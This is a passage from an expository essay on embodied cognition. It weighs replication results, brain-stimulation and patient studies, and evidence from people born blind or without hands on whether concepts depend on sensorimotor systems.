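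Glenberg and Kaschak's first experiment, with 35 participants, found an interaction of 155 milliseconds on an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. Another of their experiments found 170 milliseconds on an average of 1,871. Both effects are about 9% of the response time, similar in size to well-established effects in which one word speeds up the recognition of a related word. The result became standard evidence for embodied theories and had been cited more than 2,700 times by April 2022, according to *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023).

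Papesh (2015), in *Just Out of Reach*, reported nine experiments, eight of which did not produce the effect. Some of the eight changed the task in ways that might have hidden it, for instance by using displays that mixed up toward and away with up and down. But the last two followed the original procedure closely and still showed no sign of it.

### The replication by 18 labs

The largest test is *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021). Glenberg, Kaschak, Zwaan and Bergen all took part, so the study can't easily be dismissed as the work of hostile outsiders. The team preregistered it, publishing their methods and planned analysis before they had any results.

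Participants listened to 40 sensible sentences and 40 nonsensical ones through headphones. As each sentence began, a coloured square on the screen showed which button to press if the sentence made sense. The labs recruited 1,492 people and analysed data from 1,278, after excluding left-handers, people who made many errors and people whose English wasn't good enough.

The team also decided beforehand how to interpret effects of different sizes. They would treat anything below 50 milliseconds, or 2.5% of a two-second response, as negligible. An effect between 2.5% and 5% would fit the theory but be smaller than those in earlier studies, and an effect above 5% would fit both the theory and the earlier results.

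These thresholds made an equivalence test possible, in which researchers check whether an effect is reliably smaller than a size they would care about. This can give them positive evidence that any effect is too small to be of interest. An ordinary significance test can't provide that evidence, because failing to find a difference from zero may only mean that the study was too small.

These are the average times to let go of the button in the 12 labs that tested native English speakers:

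| | Hand moves toward the body | Hand moves away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes a transfer toward the participant | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes a transfer away from the participant | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The two matching combinations averaged 1,935 milliseconds, as did the two mismatching ones. The 95% confidence interval extended about half a percent either side of zero, well within the 2.5% threshold. In the six labs that tested fluent non-native speakers, it extended about 1% either side. No lab found a statistically significant effect.

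The study was precise enough to detect small differences. Native speakers responded about 13 milliseconds (less than 1%) sooner to sentences about transfers toward them, whichever way they had to move, and the difference was statistically reliable.

Körner and colleagues, including Glenberg, still think the effect is real but small and sensitive to timing. They cite a meta-analysis in which people were faster on matching trials when they responded soon after the sentence, and slower on matching trials when they responded later. They also point out that participants in almost all the native-speaker labs fell into two clusters, one with a positive effect and one with a negative. They speculate that some people prepared their movement before working out what the sentence meant and others afterwards, so the two effects cancelled out.

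Differences in sentence length could also explain the clusters. Each participant heard about ten sensible sentences in each of the four combinations. The recordings lasted between one and two seconds, and the timing started when the recording did. If the longer sentences on one list happened to fall in the matching combinations, everyone with that list would seem to have a negative effect, and people with a different list would seem to have a positive one. The team used four lists and rotated the sentences through the combinations, so these differences would cancel out in the overall average. Morey and colleagues suspect that differences among sentences explain part of the effect's unreliability.

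Even if the timing explanation is right, it weakens the effect as evidence. A theory that allows matching movements to be either faster or slower makes no prediction until someone specifies which delay will produce which result.

Positive reports continue to appear. In a study that Körner and colleagues describe, some people read that a "mende", an invented word, was a head fitted with electrodes, and others read that it was an artificial foot. They then judged sentences such as "You scratch your mende" by moving a hand up or down, and they were slightly faster when the movement matched the position of the body part. The effect appeared in two runs, at about 0.15 standard deviations each time. Cai, Qi and Fan (2025), in *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension*, report an effect whose direction depends on whether they had primed readers to take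 the perspective of the person acting or of the person acted on. Because the original effect failed to replicate, results like these need large preregistered replications before anyone relies on them.

Morey and colleagues conclude that their study undermines one source of evidence for embodied theories but not others, such as brain imaging and experiments that use different behavioural tasks. This seems right, because people might simulate a handover without this measurably affecting how soon they lift a finger.

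### Switching between senses

In another behavioural experiment, people read short statements such as "Blender can be loud" and decide whether the property is typical of the thing. They take longer after a statement about a different sense, such as "Cranberries can be tart", than after another statement about hearing, such as "Leaves can be rustling". Shifting attention between real sights and sounds causes a similar delay, so embodied theorists infer that people use some of the same mechanisms to think about loudness as to hear it.

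This modality-switching cost has held up better than the action-sentence effect, but it usually shrinks when people only have to decide whether a string of letters is a word, which they can do without thinking much about meaning. In one experiment, people saw two Russian adjectives at once, which removed any delay between the words. They responded faster to two visual words than to a visual word and an auditory one, but there was no reliable difference between combinations of sight and touch. If each sense has its own system and switching between systems takes time, switching between sight and touch should also slow people down.

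Patterns in language may also explain some of the delay. Words about sounds often appear near other words about sounds, so someone who learned these patterns from reading could respond faster to "loud" after "rustling" without simulating either. Körner and colleagues note that researchers have found effects of both simulation and language statistics.

### Matching pictures to sentences

In picture-matching experiments, people read a sentence and then decide whether it mentioned the object in a picture. They respond faster to an eagle with its wings spread after reading "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky", and faster to one with folded wings after reading about an eagle in its nest. The correct answer is "yes" for both pictures, because both show an eagle.

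In *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, Zwaan and Pecher (2012) tried to replicate such findings in six online experiments, two each for shape, orientation and colour. The shape and orientation effects both replicated, and the shape effect was stronger. For colour, people responded faster when the picture matched the sentence, the opposite of the original finding.

Later work supports the matching advantage for colour. Van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers*, noticed that participants in earlier experiments could have used the match between picture and sentence as a hint, because it was correlated with the correct response. They added trials that removed this correlation and still found strong evidence for a matching advantage for colour in both native and non-native speakers.

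The shape effect might still come from single words. The words "eagle" and "sky" could bring spread wings to mind even if the reader never combined them into the meaning of the sentence. This would explain why people who read that the eagle was *not* in the sky also respond faster to spread wings. In *Sentence-based mental simulations*, Schütt, Dudschig and colleagues (2022) designed sentences to rule this explanation out, such as "The egg was in the fridge as Mary ate". "Fridge" suggests an egg in its shell and "ate" suggests a peeled one, but the whole sentence describes an egg in its shell. In two experiments, people responded faster to the picture that matched the whole sentence.

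The effects of shape and colour have held up, while the effect of orientation looks weaker. But these effects mainly show which details people think of when they read. An amodal theorist can say that the reader forms a structure such as EGG with the feature UNPEELED, and that this makes a picture of an unpeeled egg easier to recognise. On that explanation, the reader has thought about the egg's appearance, but the representation is not part of any sensory system. The action-sentence effect would have been open to the same reply, since an amodal symbol for TOWARD could be used both to understand the sentence and to plan the movement.

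### Numbers that rocket

Most of this research concerns things people can see or handle, but a few experiments come closer to testing the concept MORE THAN. People respond faster to words such as "many" with a right-hand key and to words such as "few" with a left-hand key, and the same is true of larger and smaller numbers. This suggests that thinking about quantity involves something spatial, even when nothing in front of people is arranged in space.

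People associate the numbers 4 and 5 with the right when an experiment uses numbers from 0 to 5, and with the left when it uses numbers from 4 to 9. The number 5 means the same thing in both experiments, so its position can't be part of its meaning. In both cases the larger numbers in the set are on the right, which suggests that people first work out which numbers are larger and then arrange them in space.

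Lakoff and Johnson's metaphor More Is Up predicts that people who read about rising quantities will simulate upward movement. Bergen and colleagues tested a similar prediction. Schütt and colleagues report that in these experiments, sentences such as "The cork rocketed" produced a simulation effect but sentences such as "The numbers rocketed" did not, although English speakers understand both. The simulation for "The numbers rocketed" may have been too weak to measure, or people may have used it when they first learned this sense of the verb and no longer needed it. The second explanation would fit developmental embodiment but not online embodiment.

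### Action words in the brain

The motor cortex is laid out roughly like a map of the body, with separate regions for moving the tongue, the fingers and the feet. In a 2004 imaging study, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller recorded people's brain activity while they read verbs such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Verbs for each body part increased activity in motor and premotor areas associated with that part. This match is more informative than general activity in the motor system, which might only reflect preparation to press a button.

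Other researchers have found similar patterns for the senses. Words such as "cinnamon" and "garlic" produced more activity in the primary olfactory cortex than words such as "coat" and "poker". The results for action verbs are mixed, though, and Schütt and colleagues cite a study by Miller and colleagues as a conflicting result.

The 2004 study used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. These changes lag seconds behind neural activity, but people understand a word in a fraction of a second, so the scans can't show whether the motor activity came before or after understanding. To study timing, researchers use methods that track brain activity by the millisecond, such as electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields. EEG studies have found that a rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens when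 people move also weakens when they process action language. In a 2019 MEG study, Adolfo García and colleagues reported that sensorimotor reactivation can precede effects associated with more general, multimodal meaning.

Some EEG results are harder to interpret because participants were moving. *Applauding with Closed Hands* (Aravena, Hurtado and colleagues, 2010) reports larger motor potentials in a version of the compatibility task when the sentence matched the movement. But motor potentials accompany movement whether or not anyone is reading. The result suggests that the sentence affected the movement, which could happen after the participant had understood the sentence.

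### Activity that spreads from the concept

The best-known alternative explanation of these findings is Mahon and Caramazza's proposal that activity spreads from amodal concepts to sensorimotor systems. A person who reads "kick" would first access the concept KICK, which would then automatically activate the motor area for the foot, much as reading "lemon" can make the mouth water.

According to Caramazza et al. (2014), some researchers think the behavioural and imaging findings support the central claims of embodied cognition, while others think classical theories without embodiment are equally consistent with them. Körner and colleagues take an intermediate position, arguing that simulation plays some functional part in understanding without claiming that understanding requires it.

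Embodied theorists reply that the activity is too fast and too selective to be a by-product. Its speed does count against one non-embodied explanation, that people first understand a sentence and then deliberately imagine the scene, because early motor activity leaves little time for deliberate imagery. But activity can also spread very quickly from an amodal concept, so speed doesn't rule out Mahon and Caramazza's account.

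The selectivity of the activation is even weaker evidence that meaning is embodied. If KICK is an amodal concept, it still has to connect to the foot rather than the tongue, or nobody could follow the instruction "kick the ball". So Mahon and Caramazza should also expect "kick" to activate the brain area for the foot.

The order of events is a better test. If people reach an amodal concept first, signs of that concept should appear in the brain before motor activity, and García's result suggests that motor activity sometimes comes first. This is some evidence for the embodied account, but it isn't decisive, because brain activity may begin before it is strong enough for a recording to detect. A child who often hears "kick" while kicking might also form a direct link between the sound of the word and the motor system. The motor activity could then come before the concept without being part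 of it.

### How far activation should change anyone's mind

Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first theory than under the second. As an invented example, motor activity while someone processes action words might have a probability of 0.9 if the embodied account is true and 0.8 if Mahon and Caramazza's account is true. Both probabilities should be high because both accounts predict the activity.

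Someone who starts out thinking the two accounts equally likely gives each a probability of 0.5. After learning that the activity occurs, they multiply each starting probability by the probability of the evidence:

- Embodied account: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Spreading from an amodal concept: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

The new probability of the embodied account is 0.45 divided by the total of 0.85, or about 0.53. A finding widely reported in the news and textbooks could therefore barely change a careful reader's estimate. More scans of the same kind wouldn't help much either, because once it is clear that the activity occurs, both accounts predict that the next scan will show it again.

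With the same invented numbers, finding no activity would have changed the probability of the embodied account more. That result has a probability of 0.1 on the embodied account and 0.2 on the alternative, so the probability of the embodied account would have dropped from 0.5 to about 0.33. The imaging studies could therefore have counted somewhat against the embodied account, but they found activity, which fits both accounts.

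To shift a reader's belief further, researchers need a result that is more likely on one account than on the other. If a result had a probability of 0.9 on the embodied account and 0.3 on the other, finding it would raise the probability of the embodied account from 0.5 to 0.75. The obvious way to look for such a result is to test whether understanding changes when the motor system is disrupted, either by brain stimulation or by brain damage.

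A milder kind of interference is to keep the relevant part of the body busy. Solana et al. (2026) had people move a hand or a foot and choose between interpretations of sentences about actions. When people had to choose 200 milliseconds after the sentence, they picked more concrete interpretations of actions that involved the part of the body they were moving. When they had to choose after 15 seconds, people moving their feet picked more abstract interpretations of sentences about foot actions. Not every experiment found a significant effect, and Solana et al. call the evidence preliminary.

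## Checking whether understanding depends on those systems

If motor activity is part of understanding "kick", people should understand the word less well when their motor areas stop working. If the activity only spreads from an amodal concept, their understanding should not change. To test this, researchers need cases in which a sensory or motor system has stopped working properly or never existed.

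Ostarek and Bottini (2021) distinguish three possibilities in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. Simulation might be strictly necessary, so that nobody could think about kicking without it. It might help understanding without being necessary, or it might contribute nothing. The format reading, which holds that no concept exists outside sensorimotor systems, is true only if simulation is strictly necessary. If a concept consisted entirely of sensorimotor states, anyone who lost all the relevant systems would lose the concept rather than just become slower at using it.

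### Stimulating the motor cortex

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sends magnetic pulses through the scalp and briefly changes activity in the brain tissue underneath. In *Functional links between motor and language systems*, Pulvermüller, Hauk and colleagues (2005) gave right-handed people weak pulses over the arm or leg area of the left motor cortex while they decided whether strings of letters were words. People responded faster to arm words such as "pick" than to leg words such as "kick" when the pulses were over the arm area, and faster to leg words when the pulses were over the leg area. Sham stimulation did not produce this difference.

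When the experimenters used pulses to change activity in the motor system, people's responses to words changed too. Brain scans can't show this effect, because they only record activity. But the pulses made people respond faster, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone understands less without the motor cortex. Talking Brains (2008), a blog about the neuroscience of language, offered another explanation. Suppose the brain stores the concept KICK in one group of neurons and the movement in another, with connections between them. Stimulating the movement neurons would partly activate the concept neurons, and people would recognise the word sooner.

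Later experiments gave mixed results. In some, pulses over the motor cortex slowed people's judgements about action verbs. In another, the pulses had no effect, even though people had to decide whether each verb referred to an action. Barbara Tomasino and colleagues found an effect when people imagined the movement a verb described, but not when they read silently or judged how common a word was.

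Researchers also use TMS to measure how excitable the motor system is, since a pulse over the hand area makes the hand muscles twitch. In 2005, Giovanni Buccino and colleagues tested eight people and found smaller hand twitches while they listened to sentences about hand actions. Claudia Gianelli and Riccardo Dalla Volta repeated the experiment with 21 people in *Does listening to action-related sentences modulate the activity of the motor system?* and found larger twitches instead.

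Because the studies are small and their results conflict, it is unclear how many of the effects are real. In *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension stand on solid ground?*, Solana and Santiago (2022) collected 43 studies that stimulated motor areas with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents. In 40 of these, the researchers had concluded in favour of embodiment. Solana and Santiago checked the results with a p-curve, which shows the distribution of statistically significant p-values. If no effect were real, these values would be spread evenly between 0 and the usual threshold of 0.05. Real effects would make values near 0 more common.

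The values leaned towards 0, but the evidence for this was no longer reliable when they removed just one of the 32 values, and they called the analysis inconclusive. They also estimated that the studies had an average statistical power of 29%, meaning that an exact repeat of a typical study would have a 29% chance of a significant result. Yet about 70% of the results they checked were significant, which suggests that some non-significant results went unpublished or that researchers tried several analyses. Low power doesn't prove that the effects are false. All the studies could be weak tests of real effects, or half could have 55% power while the other half produced false positives at the usual rate of 5%, for an average of 30%. Solana and Santiago (2023) then reanalysed these studies with another method in *Worse than expected*.

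The strongest single test so far is negative. In *No support for a causal role of primary motor cortex in construing meaning from language*, Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2024) disrupted people's primary motor cortex and then asked them to choose between two interpretations of an action, such as "flipping a switch" or "going to sleep" for "turning off the light". The data from this preregistered experiment were more than 30 times as likely if the disruption had no effect as if it had one, so someone who began by thinking these equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of at least 0.97.

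The team's checks suggested that they had inhibited the motor cortex successfully and could have detected a small effect. But the task measured which interpretation people preferred, and a person can fully understand "turning off the light" while preferring either. CIMCYC, the research centre in Granada where Solana works, adds that other motor regions remain to be tested. *Does the Motor System Play a Causal Role In Action Language Comprehension?* (Solana, Binney and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment planned across several labs, in which participants will categorise manual, non-manual and abstract verbs after inhibitory stimulation of the hand area.

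### Interfering with vision

Researchers have had more success with vision. In one experiment that Ostarek and Bottini review, meaningless visual noise made people worse at answering whether a table is round, but not at answering whether it is furniture. In another, 205 people decided whether words referred to living things while doing a visual task with nonsense shapes. The more visual experience people have of a thing, the more the visual task interfered with their decision about its name. A similar experiment with 198 people found the corresponding pattern for motor experience and a manual task.

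These results are hard to explain if simulation contributes nothing. They fit the satnav comparison better, because people were slower or less accurate but didn't lose the concepts. The questions people were asked also matter, because an amodal theorist can accept that people picture a table to check whether it is round, provided they don't need the picture to know what a table is. Visual noise didn't remove the picture-matching effect for shape, so that effect may not depend on visual simulation at all.

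### Patients with motor disorders

Disease and injury can disrupt the motor system far more severely than a magnetic pulse can. Parkinson's disease causes tremor, rigidity and poor balance. Motor neuron disease destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Apraxia, which often follows a stroke, leaves people unable to carry out skilled movements even though their muscles still work.

Researchers have reported difficulties with action words or action concepts in all three. For example, some people with Parkinson's disease have the most difficulty with words about the limbs the disease affects most, and some have difficulty with action verbs but no general cognitive impairment.

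But many of these studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in grammar as well as in how closely they relate to action. Stacey Humphries and colleagues tested people with Parkinson's disease using tightly controlled sentences and found no evidence of an action-language deficit. A journal had reviewed the study's methods in advance. Brain disease also tends to be widespread, so a patient may have damage to both the motor system and any separate system for concepts. People with small lesions near the hand area should be more informative. In one study, such patients made more errors when judging whether a pictured hand was left or right, but not when naming actions or judging whether words had related meanings. The researchers didn't report response times, so they could have missed a slowdown.

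Some patients can no longer perform certain actions but still know about them. Binder and Desai (2011) concluded in *The Neurobiology of Semantic Memory* that when patients with sensorimotor impairments have conceptual deficits, these tend to be "subtle rather than catastrophic". This is a problem for Gallese and Lakoff's strong theory, which predicts catastrophic deficits. It is less of a problem for Barsalou's theory, because his simulators combine several senses, so a patient who can't simulate grasping a cup might still simulate watching someone grasp it.

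### Semantic dementia

Damage elsewhere in the brain does far more harm to concepts, as in semantic dementia, where tissue at the front of both temporal lobes gradually wastes away. According to *What we mean when we say semantic*, the psychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described patients with a selective loss of knowledge about meaning, and Julie Snowden and colleagues later identified and named the syndrome.

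Patients lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. John Hodges, Naida Graham and Karalyn Patterson followed a woman who could at first name pictures of a chicken, a duck and a swan but had trouble with an eagle and an ostrich. As the disease progressed, she could name fewer species, though she could still identify most as birds or animals. The loss also typically affects every sense, so a patient who has lost the concept OSTRICH doesn't recover it by hearing a description instead of seeing a picture.

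Damage to a purely visual store should leave a person's knowledge of sounds and movements intact, so it would not explain the loss across senses. Rogers and colleagues (2006) argue that the front of the temporal lobes contributes to all kinds of concepts, however people take in or express information. Alzheimer's disease and herpes encephalitis can also damage this region, but they never disrupt knowledge of meaning as selectively as the dementia does. Gorana Pobric and colleagues found further support by applying magnetic stimulation (TMS) to this region in healthy people. The participants became less efficient at tasks involving meaning, although the effect was far milder than the dementia.

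### The hub-and-spoke model

The hub-and-spoke model is an attempt to explain this pattern. *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the spokes are brain regions for vision, sound, speech, skilled action, function and valence (how good or bad something feels). They all connect to a hub at the front of the temporal lobes. When someone hears the word "ostrich", activity passes from the speech spoke to the hub, which then activates information about the bird's appearance and movements in other spokes.

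In Patterson and Rogers's account, the hub represents how similar concepts are overall and contains no features of its own. A scallop and a prawn have different shapes, colours, movements and names, so no single spoke would group them together. Because the hub learns from all the spokes at once, it can give the two similar patterns of activity, which is one way to get from a specific concept like PUG to a general one like MAMMAL.

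The model also explains why patients forget what an ostrich is before they forget what a bird is. Birds have similar patterns in the hub. Mild damage distorts the pattern for an ostrich until the patient can't distinguish it from the patterns for other birds, but it is still closer to those than to the pattern for a chair. So the patient knows that an ostrich is a bird but can't say which one. With more damage, the patient also starts to confuse birds with other animals.

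Researchers disagree about whether the hub is amodal. Rogers and colleagues call it amodal, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues call it "modality-invariant". Binder and Desai instead describe heteromodal cortex, which receives highly processed input from several senses without any one of them dominating. Leonardo Fernandino and colleagues present their account of concepts as multimodal abstractions as a framework for embodied semantics, so a theory can include something like a hub and still be embodied. *Concepts, Control, and Context* describes a similar division, in which the most strongly embodied theories barely distinguish direct experience from stored knowledge, while others add a further layer that spans the senses.

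Researchers could investigate this by checking what they can read from the hub's activity. If they could tell that THUNDER relies mostly on hearing and VELVET mostly on touch, the hub would have kept some information about the senses. If they could recover only how similar concepts are to each other, the hub would look more amodal.

An amodal hub would clearly count against the format reading. A defender could count a multimodal hub as part of the sensorimotor system, but that would stretch "sensorimotor" to cover a region that belongs to no particular sense and represents what different experiences have in common. With either kind of hub, the brain would be forming learned abstractions. A defender could better reply that the hub may only connect the places where knowledge is stored, so damaging it could block access to that knowledge without destroying it.

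### What people born blind know about colour

Patients once had working senses and may have used them to build their concepts, but people born blind never had that opportunity. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind*, a 2025 paper, says that blind and sighted adults judge how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning almost identically. As the title indicates, infants and toddlers born deaf or blind also say words for things they can't perceive.

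However, verbs such as "sparkle" aren't a decisive test. Marina Bedny and colleagues compared the judgements and found that people sorted verbs of light mostly by intensity and stability. A blaze is more intense than a twinkle, and a flicker is less steady than a glow. Sounds also differ in intensity and steadiness, so a blind person might understand these verbs by simulating sounds.

Colour is a better test because people can't hear or touch it. When researchers ask people to rate how similar colours are and plot the ratings as distances, sighted people's ratings form a colour wheel, and so do those of some people born blind. Blind people also know that two lemons tend to be the same colour but two cars may not be.

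Their knowledge has gaps, though. When Judy Kim and colleagues compared what sighted people and people born blind knew about animals' appearance, the blind participants didn't seem to know the animals' typical colours, and there were smaller differences in other properties. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups.

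*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research. Blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. Blind people therefore seem to learn an object's colour when that colour matters or when people mention it. Many of the gaps are in factual knowledge, and a sighted person who doesn't know what colour a tapir is still has the concept BROWN.

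Some people born blind might understand colours by associating them with other experiences. Locke described a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age think red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though to a lesser extent. So people can pick up at least part of this association without seeing colours, and seeing them appears to strengthen it.

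Brain imaging helps somewhat in deciding whether a colour concept like SCARLET is really a disguised sound. Bottini and colleagues scanned sighted and blind people while they judged how similar colours were. Sighted people's brains encoded the similarity in a visual region involved in colour, while blind people's encoded it in a temporal region associated with language. When people thought about the colours of fruits and vegetables in a different study, a region at the front of the upper temporal lobe encoded colour similarity in both groups, but the visual region did so only in sighted people. Sighted people may therefore have two representations of colour, one of which blind people share.

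Ostarek and Bottini conclude from the behavioural and imaging results together that sensorimotor simulation isn't strictly necessary for conceptual processing. That conclusion is reasonable but tentative. The scans show where activity occurs, but not that blind people need that activity to understand concepts. They could also miss associations that differ from person to person, since one person may associate a concept with the sound of a trumpet and another may associate it with the smell of cinnamon.

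### How people born without hands understand hand actions

Researchers often test people born without hands by showing them pictures of hands at various angles and asking whether each is a left or a right hand. Most people take longer when their own hand would be hard to move into the pictured position, and embodied theorists took this as a sign that people solve the task by simulating the movement. But researchers have found the same effect in people born without arms, including DC, the subject of the case study *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres, 2012).

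People born with one or both hands missing have typically taken about a second longer than others on this task. *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, a 2020 study, compared 17 people born with one hand, 16 who had lost a hand and 21 with two hands. All three groups had seen plenty of other people's hands but differed in their experience of controlling their own. The researchers concluded that motor control matters even for judgements about pictures.

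Recognising what someone is doing is closer to having a concept of the action. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza showed videos of familiar mimed actions, such as playing the guitar, to five people born without upper limbs and to matched controls. The videos became clearer frame by frame, so the researchers could measure how much information each person needed to recognise the action. They also showed animations in which a few moving dots marked the actor's joints. In a later paper, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, they argue that simulating a movement with the matching body part helps when an action is hard to make out.

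In other experiments, people born without hands looked ahead to where a hand was going, as people with hands do, and understood and remembered hand actions normally, though one study found that their short-term memory for actions was worse. The evidence suggests that motor simulation is useful for difficult perception and for remembering exact postures, but unnecessary for understanding what a hand is doing.

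### Filling the gap with other senses or with language

Embodied theorists can reply that people born without hands still see other people's hands. Ostarek and Bottini point to a combined analysis of brain scans in which areas for visual motion were consistently active when people thought about actions, while motor areas were not. If people with hands understand actions mostly through vision, people born without hands lack little of what they need to understand them. In that case, the evidence from people born without hands counts against theories that require motor simulation, but not against the claim that understanding requires some kind of simulation.

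This reply weakens the format reading unless its defender says beforehand which senses could fill a particular gap, because otherwise the defender can credit any success to another sense. For colour, the defender has fewer options and relies more on language. Blind people learn the word "red" from speakers who can see, so their concept may depend indirectly on other people's sight, and a language model might have inherited grounding in the same way. But a defender who argues this concedes that someone can acquire a colour concept through language without ever having seen a colour.

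People born blind know about colour, which shows that a learner can acquire a concept without the sense that matches it. This narrows the learning reading, on which no learner without a body can acquire a concept, but doesn't refute it. People born blind have bodies, and they touch lemons, eat them and talk about them with their families. No study of human beings could show that a learner can do without all the senses, because every human learner has a body.

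| Evidence | Format reading | Learning reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating the motor cortex | No reliable support; the large preregistered experiment found no effect on how people interpret actions | No bearing, since participants had already learned the words |
| Interfering with vision | Shows that visual systems help with some questions, not that concepts consist of visual states | No bearing, for the same reason |
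| Motor disorders | Counts against theories that place action concepts wholly in the motor system | Little bearing, since most patients learned the concepts before they fell ill |
| Semantic dementia | Counts against it if the hub is amodal; less clear if the hub combines several senses or only connects them | Little bearing, since the hub may have learned from the senses |
| People born blind | Counts against it, especially for colour, though associations with other senses remain possible | Shows that a learner can acquire colour concepts without colour vision, but not without a body |
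| People born without hands | Counts against a need for motor simulation, but vision may fill the gap | Shows that a learner can understand hand actions without having performed them, but not without a body |

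## Judging whether differences between contexts, bodies and cultures rule out shared meaning

The best evidence for the context and sharing readings is that people think different things when they use the same word on different occasions, and that people with different bodies or cultures associate different things with it.

### Concepts made for the occasion

People think of a piano's sound when they are about to play it and of its weight when they have to carry it upstairs. Few people think of a newspaper as flammable until they need to light a fire.

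Connell and Lynott (2014), in *Principles of representation*, give three reasons why "you can't represent the same concept twice". What people are currently perceiving directs their attention to some senses more than others, which affects how they think about absent things. Language also keeps changing what people represent, because words offer shortcuts that take less effort than simulation. Finally, concepts change as people gain experience, directly and through others.

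Only the last reason is about concepts changing. The first two are about the temporary representations that people form by drawing on their concepts, which Connell and Lynott distinguish from the concepts themselves. A person who thinks about pianos on Monday and again on Tuesday may never repeat a mental state, but they could draw on the same concept both times, even if Monday's experience slightly altered it. Connell and Lynott's slogan therefore doesn't establish the context reading.

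Barsalou pointed out in 1983 that people make up categories to suit a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet, and that these have better and worse examples just as BIRD does. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan went further in 2015, arguing that all concepts are like this. Hernández-Conde (2017) explains in *Ciclo de vida de un concepto en el marco de la cognición* that, for them, a concept is a pattern of information that becomes active in response to cues and exists only while someone is using it. These cues range from momentary ones, such as whatever the brain was just doing, to lifelong ones, such as having a particular body or speaking a particular language. On this view, bodies and cultures are just long-lasting contexts, so the context reading leads naturally to the sharing reading.

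Hernández-Conde agrees that concepts in use depend on context, but he objects that Casasanto and Lupyan never explain what stored information the mind builds them from. He suggests that the mind stores a location for each concept in a space where similar things are close together. Context changes which dimensions of the space matter and which other concepts are relevant, so a person can classify the same object differently on different days without the stored location changing. Storage also explains how people keep learning about a kind of thing. Someone who hears that pianos go out of tune has to connect this to what she already knew about pianos.

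People's judgements are fairly stable. Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, describes experiments in which Barsalou had people rank the members of a category twice by how typical they were, for example whether archery is a typical sport. The correlation between a person's two rankings fell as the gap between them grew to 24 hours, then levelled off at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Casasanto and Lupyan could reply that people rebuild similar concepts from the same memories. But then something in memory stays much the same, and the disagreement is partly about whether to call it a concept.

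### Throwing with the other hand

Left-handers and right-handers grow up in the same families and speak the same languages, but they use their bodies differently. If people understand "throw" by simulating their own throwing, the two groups should use opposite sides of the brain to understand the word, because each side mainly controls the opposite hand.

Roel Willems, Peter Hagoort and Casasanto tested this in *Body-Specific Representations of Action Verbs* by scanning people while they decided whether strings of letters were words. Verbs for hand actions produced more activity in the left premotor cortex of right-handers and the right premotor cortex of left-handers.

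Attempts to replicate this pattern have had mixed results. It reappeared when people read phrases about their own actions, such as "you write". But Olaf Hauk and Friedemann Pulvermüller found that words for one-handed actions mainly activated the left motor cortex in both groups. They attributed this to the left hemisphere's dominance in language.

A behavioural finding about handedness has held up better. Casasanto asked people to place a good animal and a bad animal on either side of a cartoon character. Right-handers tended to put the good animal on the right, and left-handers on the left. Yuki Yamada and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries and found the same thing. This is good evidence that people's bodies influence what they associate with the abstract concept GOOD.

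But neither finding shows that the two groups mean different things. Left-handers and right-handers call the same events throws, whichever hand the thrower uses. In the experiment with the animals, both groups had to understand which animal was good before they could decide where to put it. The groups differ in the vehicle, or in something that comes to mind along with the concept.

Handedness is also a small bodily difference. A defender of the sharing reading could reasonably expect an animal with fins to differ from people much more than left-handers differ from right-handers, but would need other evidence to show this.

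### Uphill and downhill on a table

Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use compass directions even for small objects nearby, where an English speaker would say "left" or "right". Tzeltal speakers in the hills of southern Mexico similarly use "uphill" and "downhill", even for things on a flat table. Differences like these came up in the 2013 exchange about "there".

Stephen Levinson and colleagues tested whether such differences extend beyond speech. In one task, a person looks at a row of toy animals, turns around to face another table, and rebuilds the row there. Dutch speakers tended to keep the left-hand animal on their left, which reversed its compass direction. Tzeltal speakers tended to keep it at the same uphill or downhill end, which moved it to their other side.

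"The same row" is ambiguous in this task, and both answers are correct, so Peggy Li, Linda Abarbanell and colleagues gave Tzeltal speakers problems with only one correct answer. The participants easily solved problems that required tracking positions relative to their own bodies, and generally did better on these than on problems that suited their language. They could therefore use both systems, even though they habitually used one.

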